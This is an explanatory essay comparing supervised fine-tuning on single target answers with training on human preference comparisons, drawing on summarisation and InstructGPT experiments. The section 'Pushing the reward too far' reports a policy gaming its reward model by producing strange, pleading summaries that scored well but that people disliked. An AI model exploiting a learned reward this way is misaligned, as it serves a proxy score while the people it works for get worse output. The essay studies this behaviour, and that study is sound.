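# Why fine-tuning on one correct answer per prompt struggles with open-ended and abstract behaviours

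## How fine-tuning on one answer per prompt works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on written examples that each pair a prompt with one answer. When the prompts are instructions or questions, it is usually called instruction fine-tuning. SFT is typically the first step in turning a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers. Demonstrators, who are people or sometimes stronger models, write the answers. The target answer is the one text the model is trained to reproduce for a given prompt.

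Fine-tuning on one answer per prompt suits a question like "What is the capital of the United States?", where one short answer is right and nearly everything else is wrong. But much of what people want from an assistant can be done well in countless ways, such as replying gently to bad news, telling a good story or writing clean code. For these tasks, most people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write a definitive one. Many researchers therefore conclude that these behaviours should be trained using people's judgements of answers. Whether they are right depends partly on what training on a single answer does to a model.

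### From predicting text to copying answers

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which can be a single token but more often splits into "learn" and "-ing". The model reads the tokens so far, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, as Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) set out in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*:

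p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × p(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) × …

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If a model gives each token of a hundred-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Even a model that writes very well gives any particular long answer a tiny probability and spreads the rest over variants.

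A model is first pretrained to predict the next token in text, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens of it, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The pretrained model knows a lot but does not behave like an assistant. In Lambert's example, a pretrained Llama model given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" names George W. Bush, then goes straight on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A version with further training gives the name in a full sentence, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

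SFT keeps the pretraining objective and changes the data. It minimises the log loss of the target answer:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t of the target, y_<t is all the target tokens before it, and the sum runs over all positions. A target token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it probability 1, and adds more the lower its probability is. Minimising this sum is the same as making the target answer as likely as possible.

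### One target answer

Suppose a user writes that a magazine has rejected her essay and that she is disappointed. The target answer begins "That must sting". At the first position, the model gives a probability of 0.40 to "That", 0.35 to "I'm", which would lead to an equally gentle reply, 0.20 to the neutral "Well", and 0.05 to the harsh "Obviously". The loss at this position is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92.

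Training lowers the loss by moving against its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and then converts these scores into probabilities. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient for the logit of token k as p_k − Q_k, where p_k is the model's probability and Q_k is the probability that the training target assigns. In ordinary SFT, Q is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other token. The gradient is therefore −0.60 for "That", the demonstrated token, +0.35 for "I'm", +0.20 for "Well" and +0.05 for "Obviously", so training raises the logit for "That" and lowers the other three.

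Training pushes the gentle alternative down seven times as hard as the harsh one, although nothing in the formula refers to tone. *SRFT* (2025) states the general rule that training pushes each non-target token down in proportion to its current probability. "I'm" gets the larger push because the model already gave it a higher probability, as a decent pretrained model tends to do for good alternatives.

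One full-size step on the logits takes "That" from 40% to about 61%, "I'm" from 35% to 21%, and "Obviously" from 5% to 4%. In practice, a step changes the model's shared weights, not the logits directly, so these figures only show the direction. The harsh opening, "Obviously", becomes rarer, but "I'm" goes from seven times as likely as "Obviously" to only about five times as likely. If training kept repeating this example with nothing to counter it, the loss would keep falling until "That" had all the probability. Xie and colleagues describe the assumption behind this training as treating every token in the data as an ideal and uniquely correct target.

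### Many demonstrators

SFT works better than this suggests, because a dataset holds thousands of examples and different demonstrators open their replies differently. Suppose half of them start with "That", 40% with "I'm", 10% with "Well" and none with "Obviously". The average gradient on each word's logit is then the model's probability for that word minus the share of demonstrators who started with it.

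| Opening | Model's probability | Gradient, "That" as only target | Demonstrators' share | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That (gentle) | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| I'm (gentle) | 0.35 | +0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Well (neutral) | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Obviously (harsh) | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |

Training raises a logit when its gradient is negative, so it now raises the logits of both gentle openings and lowers those of the other two. The average gradient is zero, and the average loss is at its minimum, only when the model uses each opening as often as the demonstrators do. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a small model that learns from a large one. The log loss on a single token sampled from the large model is an unbiased estimate of the loss against the large model's full probability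 distribution over the next token.

Although each example trains the model towards one wording, the examples together train it towards the demonstrators' whole distribution of wordings, so having only one target per prompt doesn't by itself make the method fail.

However, demonstrators rarely answer the same prompt many times, so the cancelling has to happen across similar prompts. For example, one person's reply about a rejected essay must offset another's about a failed driving test. This works better the more the model treats the two situations alike instead of memorising individual examples. Wang and colleagues also caution that their equivalence holds on average over unlimited data. With finite data and a model of limited size, training on single tokens can produce a different model from training on full distributions.

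### Two directions of divergence

The gap between the model's distribution and the demonstrators' has a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p over the same set of answers,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

KL(demonstrators ‖ model) is zero when the model matches the demonstrators and positive otherwise. In the table above, the average loss is about 1.04. Of that, 0.94 is the entropy of the demonstrators' choices, which measures how varied they are. Training cannot remove this part. The other 0.10 is the KL divergence. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) give this split for SFT in general. The loss equals the divergence plus a constant, so lowering one lowers the other.

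The order of the two distributions matters a great deal. For example, demonstrators might open with "That" half the time and "I'm" half the time, while the model gives "That" a probability of 0.98 and "I'm" only 0.02.

- With the demonstrators first, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.98) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.02), or about 1.27.
- With the model first, it is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.5) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.5), or about 0.60.

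As the model's probability of "I'm" falls to zero, the first figure grows without limit, while the second never exceeds 0.69. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves more generally that if demonstrators give some group of answers any positive share of the time, the SFT loss goes to infinity as the model's share for that group goes to zero. So the log loss protects alternatives, provided they appear in the data.

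If the model instead puts 0.45 on each gentle opening and 0.10 on "Obviously", which no demonstrator uses, the divergence is 0.11 with the demonstrators first and infinite with the model first. This is awkward for anyone who wants a reliably gentle assistant, because SFT minimises the first divergence, which penalises snapping at one user in ten far less than neglecting one of the two gentle openings.

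### Two objections from the classroom

University courses usually raise two objections to SFT before introducing learning from preferences, and the calculations above help in judging both. In the Stanford lecture *Post-training*, Yang (2026) first notes that good written answers are expensive, then turns to subtler problems. One is that open-ended creative tasks, such as writing a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, have no right answer.

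This is correct for a single training example but too strong for a whole dataset. At best, SFT can reproduce the range of stories that demonstrators write, and that range might be wide. The remaining concern is that nobody can write enough grasshopper stories to cover the range for each prompt, so the model has to infer it from other requests.

The other objection is that language modelling penalises all token errors equally, though some are much worse than others. Yang uses the sentence "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". Calling it an adventure show would be a small mistake, but calling it a musical would be wrong. If the model gives "fantasy" a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "adventure" or to "musical".

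Averaging over demonstrators partly fixes this, because some writers do call the show an adventure and hardly any call it a musical. But the averages only reflect how often people use a word, which is a poor guide to the harm it does. The earlier model that opens with "Obviously" one time in ten would have exactly the same loss if it opened with "Sorry" that often instead, even though "Sorry" is a kind opening that no demonstrator happened to use. This objection seems the stronger of the two, since more data of the same kind does not remove it.

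Slides from Stanford (2025) add that humans write suboptimal answers. If a tenth of the demonstrators are curt, the model with the lowest loss is also curt a tenth of the time, because it matches the frequencies in its training data.

Some researchers keep the written answers but change the training target. Xie and colleagues show that a family of SFT variants all weaken each token's effect on training, for instance by scaling it with the model's own probability for that token. In the rejected-essay example, that would shrink every change to 0.4 of its size, but "I'm" would still fall seven times as much as "Obviously". Their own method also moves part of the target's probability to alternatives that a stronger model favours, and it did better than the other methods in all ten settings they tried. Those were reasoning tasks, so the result is weak evidence about tone, but it shows that SFT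 need not treat one wording as the only correct one.

### The demonstrator's words and the model's own

During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's preceding words (y_<t in the loss formula), but in use it continues from whatever it has written itself. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality exposure bias.

In the example of the user with the rejected essay, the model might happen to open with "Obviously". No target answer starts that way, so no example shows how to get from there to a kind reply. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) explains that ordinary SFT leaves this gap because training resets the text to the demonstrator's version after each guess, however wrong, so the model never learns to recover from its mistakes. The same problem arose in the 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network called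 ALVINN to steer a van by imitating a human driver. Because the human stayed near the middle of the road, the network had no examples of steering back to it.

How much this matters depends on the text. Wang and colleagues distinguish positions where the next token must be exact from positions where several would work. Writing "−" for "+" in a derivation can ruin everything after it, while writing "great" for "excellent" in a chat usually changes nothing. In favour of single targets, they report that a small model trained on a mixture of single sampled tokens and the large model's full probabilities did better than one trained on the full probabilities alone, even though it matched the large model less closely during training. They attribute this to single targets concentrating probability where a wrong token would do serious damage. The same concentration reduces variety where many tokens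 would work.

### Judging answers instead of writing them

The main alternative starts from preference comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. A demonstration dataset contains only a courteous apology, while a preference dataset also contains a worse reply, which tells the student to say that he was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The worse reply provides an example of what to avoid.

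Yang explains that raters compare answers instead of scoring each one because people's scores are noisy and poorly calibrated. A rater may be unsure whether a summary that exaggerates the damage in an earthquake report deserves 3.2, 4.1 or 6.6, but still easily rank it between a good summary and a useless one.

People cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score r. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another is σ(r_preferred − r_other), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The reward model's loss on one comparison is

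−log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

If the kinder reply scores 1.5 and the harsher one 0.5, the assumed probability of preferring the kinder reply is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Both the probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes neither, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

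Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, which is called the policy and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The policy writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward model predicts human judgements.

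The update has more in common with SFT than its name suggests. Woodward and colleagues show this for a closely related method that they use on physics problems, where a program checks the answers. Its loss is roughly the usual log loss, except that the model writes the answers itself and each answer has a weight. The weight is positive if the answer did better than the average attempt and negative if it did worse, so training penalises bad answers directly.

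### The KL penalty

A policy that chases a score without restraint may drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. The policy π maximises

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the lecture *Learning from Human Feedback*, the reason for the penalty is that it keeps the model from producing gibberish that fools the reward model, as Yang, in *Learning from Human Feedback*, puts it to students.

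Zeng and colleagues derive the best policy under this objective. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose the four openings in the essay example stand for complete replies, β is 1, and the scores are 1 for both gentle replies, 0 for the neutral one and −2 for the harsh one. "That" then goes from 40% to 48%, "I'm" from 35% to 42%, "Well" from 20% to 9%, and "Obviously" from 5% to 0.3%. Both gentle replies gain while keeping the same ratio to each other, and the harsh one almost vanishes, which a single SFT example could not achieve.

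This result depends on the two gentle replies having equal scores. Suppose the reward model gives "I'm" 1.0 and "That" 0.9, a difference no reader would defend. At β = 0.01, "I'm" gets almost all the probability. So a learned score can narrow a policy to one wording, just as a single target can.

In this objective, the policy comes first in the divergence. Chen and colleagues call that order reverse KL and the SFT order forward KL, but Zeng and colleagues call the policy-first order forward, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Chen and colleagues also show that maximising the penalised score is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the best policy just described. In their terms, a common intuition is that forward KL spreads a model over everything in the data, while reverse KL lets it settle on one good region.

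The intuition doesn't reliably predict what happens. Chen and colleagues tested it using bell curves to represent old knowledge and a new task. When the model was a single curve, the forward direction preserved slightly more of the old knowledge. When the model had two curves, which is arguably more realistic, the reverse direction learned the new task and left the old curve largely intact, while the forward direction moved probability away from the old curve.

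### What people can judge but not demonstrate

Open-endedness and abstractness are often discussed together, but they are separate properties. A behaviour is open-ended if many different outputs are equally acceptable, and abstract if it is a quality of the whole output that no particular words define. Naming an even number is open-ended but not abstract, because any programmer can write a check for it. Translating a contract clause faithfully is abstract but less open-ended, since perhaps only a handful of translations would be acceptable. Gentleness is both open-ended and abstract. "That must sting" and "That was predictable" share their first word, but their tone differs because of how they affect the reader.

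Training on a single target works poorly for open-ended behaviours because the target leaves out the other good answers. Abstract behaviours are also difficult, since the loss is calculated from tokens and has no term for the quality itself. Yang asks students how they would write a loss function for what is safe, ethical or socially acceptable. Lambert gives the usual reply that many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to write down as an exact reward, and that comparisons turn those judgements into something a model can train on.

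Verma (2026) argues in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that imitation can reach anything people can demonstrate, but "cannot reach anything you can only judge." The book opens with a model trained on thousands of expert search sessions, in which people saw thin results and searched again before answering. Given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned what a search session looks like but not how to judge when to keep searching.

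One search agent is weak evidence for such a general claim, and the remedy in that case was a reward that a program could check, not a model of human taste. Verma also advises readers to stay with SFT when they only need a format, a fixed procedure or a tone. Tone is a standard example of something people recognise more easily than they define, so the advice depends heavily on tone being all the reader needs. Many people can write a kind reply to a disappointed author, even if none of them can write the definitive one. The claim would be wrong about gentleness if a model trained on such replies were as gentle with new users and new disappointments as a model trained on comparisons.

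## Summaries and general instructions: target answers against human preferences

The case for training on judgements instead of written answers goes back to two OpenAI experiments, one on summaries and one on general instructions. Researchers fine-tuned a language model on target answers, then trained it further on people's comparisons of answers. In both experiments, people clearly preferred the version with the extra training. It is less clear how much of the gain came from using comparisons, because in one experiment they came from people who were better briefed than the writers of the target answers, and in the other they mostly covered different prompts.

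### Three faults in maximum likelihood

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argued that SFT maximises the likelihood of human-written text, while developers want text that people judge to be good. They attributed this mismatch to three faults discussed in the previous section: the log loss penalises an invented fact no more than a different synonym, the model has to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones, and exposure bias can make its output worse in use.

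One of their examples illustrates the first fault. A woman with two jobs wrote on Reddit that she had forgotten to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so the boss had given her no shifts that week. The supervised model's summary put her on the schedule for the wrong week. The summary was wrong by only a few words, but a human rater gave it 3 out of 7 overall, compared with 6 for the woman's own summary and 5 for one from a model trained on human feedback.

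The second fault appeared in a standard collection of news articles, where the target summaries are the "highlights" that news sites print beside a story. Raters gave these highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Length explained most of the difference, but the opening sentences still scored slightly higher after the researchers corrected for it. They then read 20 cases where raters strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, the highlights added information not in the article. A model that imitated these highlights perfectly would therefore be rated no better than a program that copies the first three sentences of each article.

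Poor data can spoil comparisons too. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, raters favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the resulting model wrote summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought were fairly bad. Stiennon and colleagues therefore put a lot of work into their raters.

### From Reddit posts to a reward

The main experiment used Reddit posts that included the poster's own short summary, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". From about 3 million such posts, the researchers kept 123,169 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, a narrow range chosen to limit the effect of length. More than half came from a single forum about relationships. The researchers fine-tuned models of several sizes, using the posters' summaries as the target answers.

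Next they collected 64,832 comparisons. A rater saw a post and two summaries, which might come from the post's author, a supervised model or a later version of the policy, and chose the better one. Raters judged how faithfully each summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. To keep this in mind, they wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post. New raters went through paid training, and the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On a sample of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Even the researchers, who had defined the task, agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Picking at random would give 50% agreement.

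The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons, using the loss from the previous section. They then trained the supervised model against the reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small, and added a KL penalty. The penalty was meant to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model had seen and to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single answer.

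Raters compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries the posters had written. They preferred the model's summaries 61% of the time for a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and 43% of the time for a supervised model ten times as large. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Raters gave a perfect overall score to 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' summaries. The improvement was largest in coverage, or how much of the important information a summary included.

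The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which might alone explain their better coverage. To check, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which systems had written the summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate the result for summaries of equal length. The larger feedback model's share fell by about 5 points, to around 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

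The gains also carried over to news articles. The larger feedback model, trained only on Reddit posts, did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news highlights. Those highlights were poor, however, so the comparison is less demanding than it sounds.

### Likelihood as a judge of quality

SFT raises the probability of target answers, so it matters whether more probable summaries are better. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with pairs of summaries from the same model. They measured how often a rater chose the summary with the higher probability under a supervised model, how often a rater chose the one with the higher reward score, and how often two raters made the same choice.

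| Writer of both summaries | Match with supervised model's probability | Match with reward score | Match with another rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 62% | 71% | 69% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion parameters | 54% | 70% | 71% |
| Feedback-trained, 6.7 billion parameters | 47% | 62% | 60% |

The probability that a supervised model assigned to a summary only weakly predicted raters' preferences among the smaller model's summaries, and it did not predict their preferences among the feedback-trained model's summaries. Using a larger supervised model to calculate the probabilities did not reliably help. The reward model agreed with a rater about as often as a second rater did.

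Length is again part of the problem, since longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. In these pairs, the supervised model gave the shorter summary the higher probability about seven times in ten, while raters slightly preferred the longer one. A measure corrected for length would probably have done better, although the table does not show by how much.

The reward model also detected the kind of error that log loss misses. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which changes few words but reverses the meaning, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When raters made small edits to improve a summary, it scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, close to the 84% rate at which a separate group of people preferred the edited version.

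### Pushing the reward too far

A reward model whose scores match human preferences on ordinary summaries can still be badly wrong about unusual ones, and reinforcement learning tends to produce those unusual summaries. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. As the policies moved further from the supervised model, raters liked the summaries more at first, then less and less, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

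The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model, compared with 14 to 18 for the final policies. Its summaries still had the rough gist of each post, but it wrote them all in the same strange way. It described a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby. It also used "stubbornly" for a landlord who would not repair a fridge and a roommate who kept someone's rent. Most summaries ended with a rude demand for change and a plea such as "pls halp".

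Another of their tests suggests where the pleas came from. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the posters' own summaries. A reward model of the same size as the one behind the strange summaries preferred the version with the added question about two times in three, while the larger reward model preferred the original about three times in four. Most of the training posts came from forums where people do ask for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned that a request for help goes with a good summary. The policy then exaggerated this pattern.

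SFT does not fail this way, because its target is always text a person wrote. But a fixed answer gives little protection once similarity to it becomes a score to maximise. The researchers also generated many summaries per post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

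### Better judgements or a better method

Reddit users wrote the target answers in this experiment. They had no instructions from the researchers and may not have been trying to write a summary that could stand alone. Paid raters trained to judge summaries by that standard made the comparisons, and raters with the same training judged the final summaries. The supervised models were therefore judged by a standard that the writers of their training examples may not have been trying to meet.

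A model that imitated the Reddit authors perfectly would win about half of its comparisons with them, since its summaries would be indistinguishable from theirs. The large supervised model won 43%, about 7 points short of that. The other 11 points of the 18-point gap between it and the feedback model come from the feedback model doing better than the authors, which would have been hard for any model that learned only from them. This split is rough because the models always chose their most likely next token instead of sampling, which can make a model a little better or worse than the people it imitates. Still, SFT seems to have achieved most of what it could with these targets.

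For a fair test, Stiennon and colleagues would have had to pay the trained raters to write summaries for as long as they spent comparing them, then fine-tune a model on those summaries. The researchers acknowledged this and said it would have cost too much.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports a control in which the same kind of supervised model was fine-tuned again on only the preferred summary from each pair. This did not significantly improve the model. The paper also trained the supervised model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses both summaries. DPO needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting point. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model beat the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time, and a PPO model beat them 57% of the time.

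This control is limited evidence for the method. It used the same judgements and changed only how they were used, but the preferred summaries were not especially good targets. Suppose that both summaries in a pair come from the same model and the rater keeps the better one. According to a formula Stiennon and colleagues used, choosing the best of N samples gives a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N from the original model. For N = 2 this is only 0.19, compared with the 14 to 18 that their final policies reached, so even perfect imitation of the winners would barely change the model. The control shows that SFT on slightly better model-written answers achieves little, but not that SFT on excellent answers would achieve little.

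The advantage of reinforcement learning itself is also less certain than the original result suggests. In a small human evaluation in *Direct Preference Optimization*, people preferred the SFT model's summary to the PPO model's 43% of the time. With 122 responses, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the two could be nearly equal. In *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), which proposes a rival algorithm, the PPO model won only 41% of comparisons against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4, while a DPO model won 58%. Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, so this result is probably better evidence of how easily PPO goes wrong than of how well it can work. In *SLiC-HF* (2023), a simpler method that also learns from comparisons, but without PPO, clearly beat SFT on the same posts. These results suggest that learning from comparisons helps,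 but that the benefit is easily lost with the wrong algorithm.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) supplied the baseline that was missing in 2020. The same trained raters wrote and compared summaries of short book passages, and the researchers measured performance against the time each type of data took to produce. With 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations, imitation did about as well as reinforcement learning on comparisons. Beyond 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations, additional comparisons helped far more than additional demonstrations, and raters produced comparisons three times as fast.

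This is the best evidence on the question because the same people provided both the demonstrations and the comparisons. It suggests that comparisons have a real advantage that depends on scale and comes partly from speed. It also shows that demonstrations are not redundant, since the reinforcement learning started from a model already trained on them.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, found a similar pattern with newer models. They fixed the total number of training examples and varied the split between demonstrations, used for SFT, and comparisons, used for DPO. Over more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks, SFT alone did best with fewer than 1,000 examples, while at larger totals it was better to include more comparisons. On the Reddit summaries, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations.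 Using no demonstrations worked poorly. The demonstrations for this task were again summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts, so the result has the same weakness as the original experiment. It is more informative about how to divide training examples when only mediocre demonstrations are available.

My reading of these controls would be too strong if it dismissed the 2020 result.

Training on comparisons produced better summaries than the Reddit posters' own, and several later methods repeated this result. But the gap between 61% and 43% combines the effects of comparisons and better-briefed people, and no experiment has separated the two on the Reddit data.

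### From summaries to general instructions

Summarising is a single task with a fairly clear standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

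The researchers used SFT to train a model on target answers that about 40 contractors wrote for roughly 13,000 prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine model answers per prompt. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs, so the reward model learned from far more comparisons than there were prompts. The researchers then trained the supervised model with PPO and a KL penalty, as in the summary experiment.

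Most of the customers' requests had no single right answer. Contractors sorted them by type and found that about 57% were open-ended generation or brainstorming, such as writing a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach or listing five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Classification and question answering made up about 18%.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest supervised model 73% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. These contractors had also supplied the training data, so the researchers hired a second group who had not. The second group's preferences were similar, so the models had learned more than the tastes of a few people. The extra training lowered performance on several public tests of reading and translation. Mixing in some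 of the original pretraining reduced these losses but did not remove all of them.

As a test of learned objectives against target answers, though, the experiment has a serious imbalance in its prompts.

| Training stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on target answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

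The final evaluation used customers' prompts, but such prompts made up only 11% of those used for SFT, compared with 80% for the reward model and all of them for reinforcement learning. The SFT prompts were also less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers built several from the same instruction by changing its examples. The target answers were short, averaging 38 tokens, or about two sentences, for prompts written by contractors, which gives a model little practice at writing stories.

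None of the supervised baselines was trained on written answers to most of those customer prompts. A model trained that way might have closed part of the gap. The 73% is therefore good evidence that the whole procedure works, but weaker evidence that target answers could not have taught the same behaviour.

### The same method with different targets

The researchers also compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 models fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Contractors preferred the FLAN model to the supervised baseline in about 30% of comparisons, and the T0 model in about 27%. They preferred InstructGPT to each of these models nearly 80% of the time.

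The supervised baseline that beat both models was also instruction fine-tuned, so these results are not evidence against instruction fine-tuning, as people sometimes assume. The baseline had about 13,000 examples, while the FLAN and T0 models each trained on nearly 900,000, but the content of the examples differed. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public datasets favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, and that their inputs are less varied than real requests. A model that has mostly learned to pick a label or give a brief answer is poorly prepared to write a story. This part of the experiment therefore supports SFT on well-chosen answers, since a much smaller set of target answers can produce a better model if it is closer to what people ask for.

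### Validation loss and human ratings

Researchers usually keep some examples out of training and calculate the log loss on them, which is called the validation loss. When it starts to rise, the model is overfitting, and the usual advice is to stop training. Ouyang and colleagues saw their supervised models' validation loss rise after one epoch, a single pass through the training data. They continued for 16 epochs because the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving. They chose their supervised models by reward score, which predicted human preferences better than the validation loss did.

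They did not test why this happens, but the arithmetic of the log loss probably explains it. Suppose a held-out prompt has two equally good answers, A and B, and demonstrators write each half the time. After one epoch, the model gives a probability of 0.40 to each good answer and 0.20 to bad answers. After many epochs, it gives 0.95 to A, 0.04 to B and 0.01 to bad answers.

- The early loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92.
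- The later loss is −0.5 ln 0.95 − 0.5 ln 0.04, or about 1.64.

The validation loss has nearly doubled, while the chance of a bad answer has fallen from one in five to one in a hundred. The loss rises because the model has become very confident in wording A, and half of the demonstrators chose the other wording. A rater sees one answer at a time, usually A, and is happy with it.

The log loss correctly reflects that the model has almost stopped producing B, which ratings of single answers cannot reveal. The later model is better for someone who wants one good reply, but it may be worse for someone who asks for ten different story ideas. The result shows that log loss can be a poor guide to quality on open-ended requests, and that training longer to reduce it can still produce better answers.

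It also raises a doubt about the summary experiment, because Stiennon and colleagues trained their supervised models for a single epoch. They had nearly ten times as many examples, so the models were not necessarily undertrained, but longer training might have strengthened the baseline.

### Later training pipelines

Developers have since changed most parts of this procedure. Raghavendra and colleagues report that many pipelines in 2025 still began with SFT and then trained on preferences, often using DPO instead of a separate reward model and PPO, but that some reasoning models improved through reinforcement learning without any SFT first. In the 2026 work on physics problems and search agents described in the previous section, a program checks the answers, so nobody has to compare them. Models can also replace people in writing and judging answers. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about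 0.23 cents for each answer GPT-4o wrote and 0.11 cents for each comparison it made, whereas they cite prices of 50 cents to a dollar for a human-written answer and 67 cents for a human comparison. In Stiennon and colleagues' older experiments, the target summaries came from untrained Reddit users and the preference judgements came from trained raters. That difference in skill disappears when a developer uses one strong model for both jobs.

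## A provable case: many correct answers, only one shown

In the experiments on summaries and instructions, the training method and the skill of the people involved changed together. A theorem can isolate the effect of the training method by assuming that every target answer is correct. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption and proves that maximising likelihood can fail however many examples it is given, and that another method succeeds with the same target answers.

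### One correct answer per question

In this setting, each question has a set of correct answers, which may be enormous. The learner receives m questions, each with one correct answer from a demonstrator, and is never told which other answers are correct. It then answers new questions of the same kind, and any correct answer counts. The learner succeeds if its accuracy is within a small margin ε of the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator is always right and ε is 0.01, the learner must be right at least 99% of the time.

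An answer is "correct" here if it deserves full credit, so a gentle reply could be correct as well as a valid proof. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which any complete set of solutions would win, whatever its approach, wording or punctuation.

The same situation arises when developers train agents to operate software by clicking and typing. As *GUI-Libra* (2026) points out, the training data show one action for each state of the screen, although several would often work. The demonstrated action is right, but a different one may be right or wrong.

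Matching the demonstrator's accuracy can be much easier than matching the frequencies of her answers, which is what SFT trains a model to do. In an extreme case, every answer to every question is correct, so a learner needs no examples to be fully accurate. But it cannot reproduce the demonstrator's choices on questions it has never seen, because she may have chosen arbitrarily each time. Joshi and colleagues prove that no number of examples fixes this if the pool of questions is large enough.

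### Simple demonstrators or simple rules

Learning to answer new questions requires an assumption about how they relate to the old ones. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, limited set Π. Likelihood maximisation then works well. If the demonstrator is always correct, the maximum-likelihood policy in Π has an error rate of at most a small multiple of log|Π|/m, where |Π| is the number of policies in the set.

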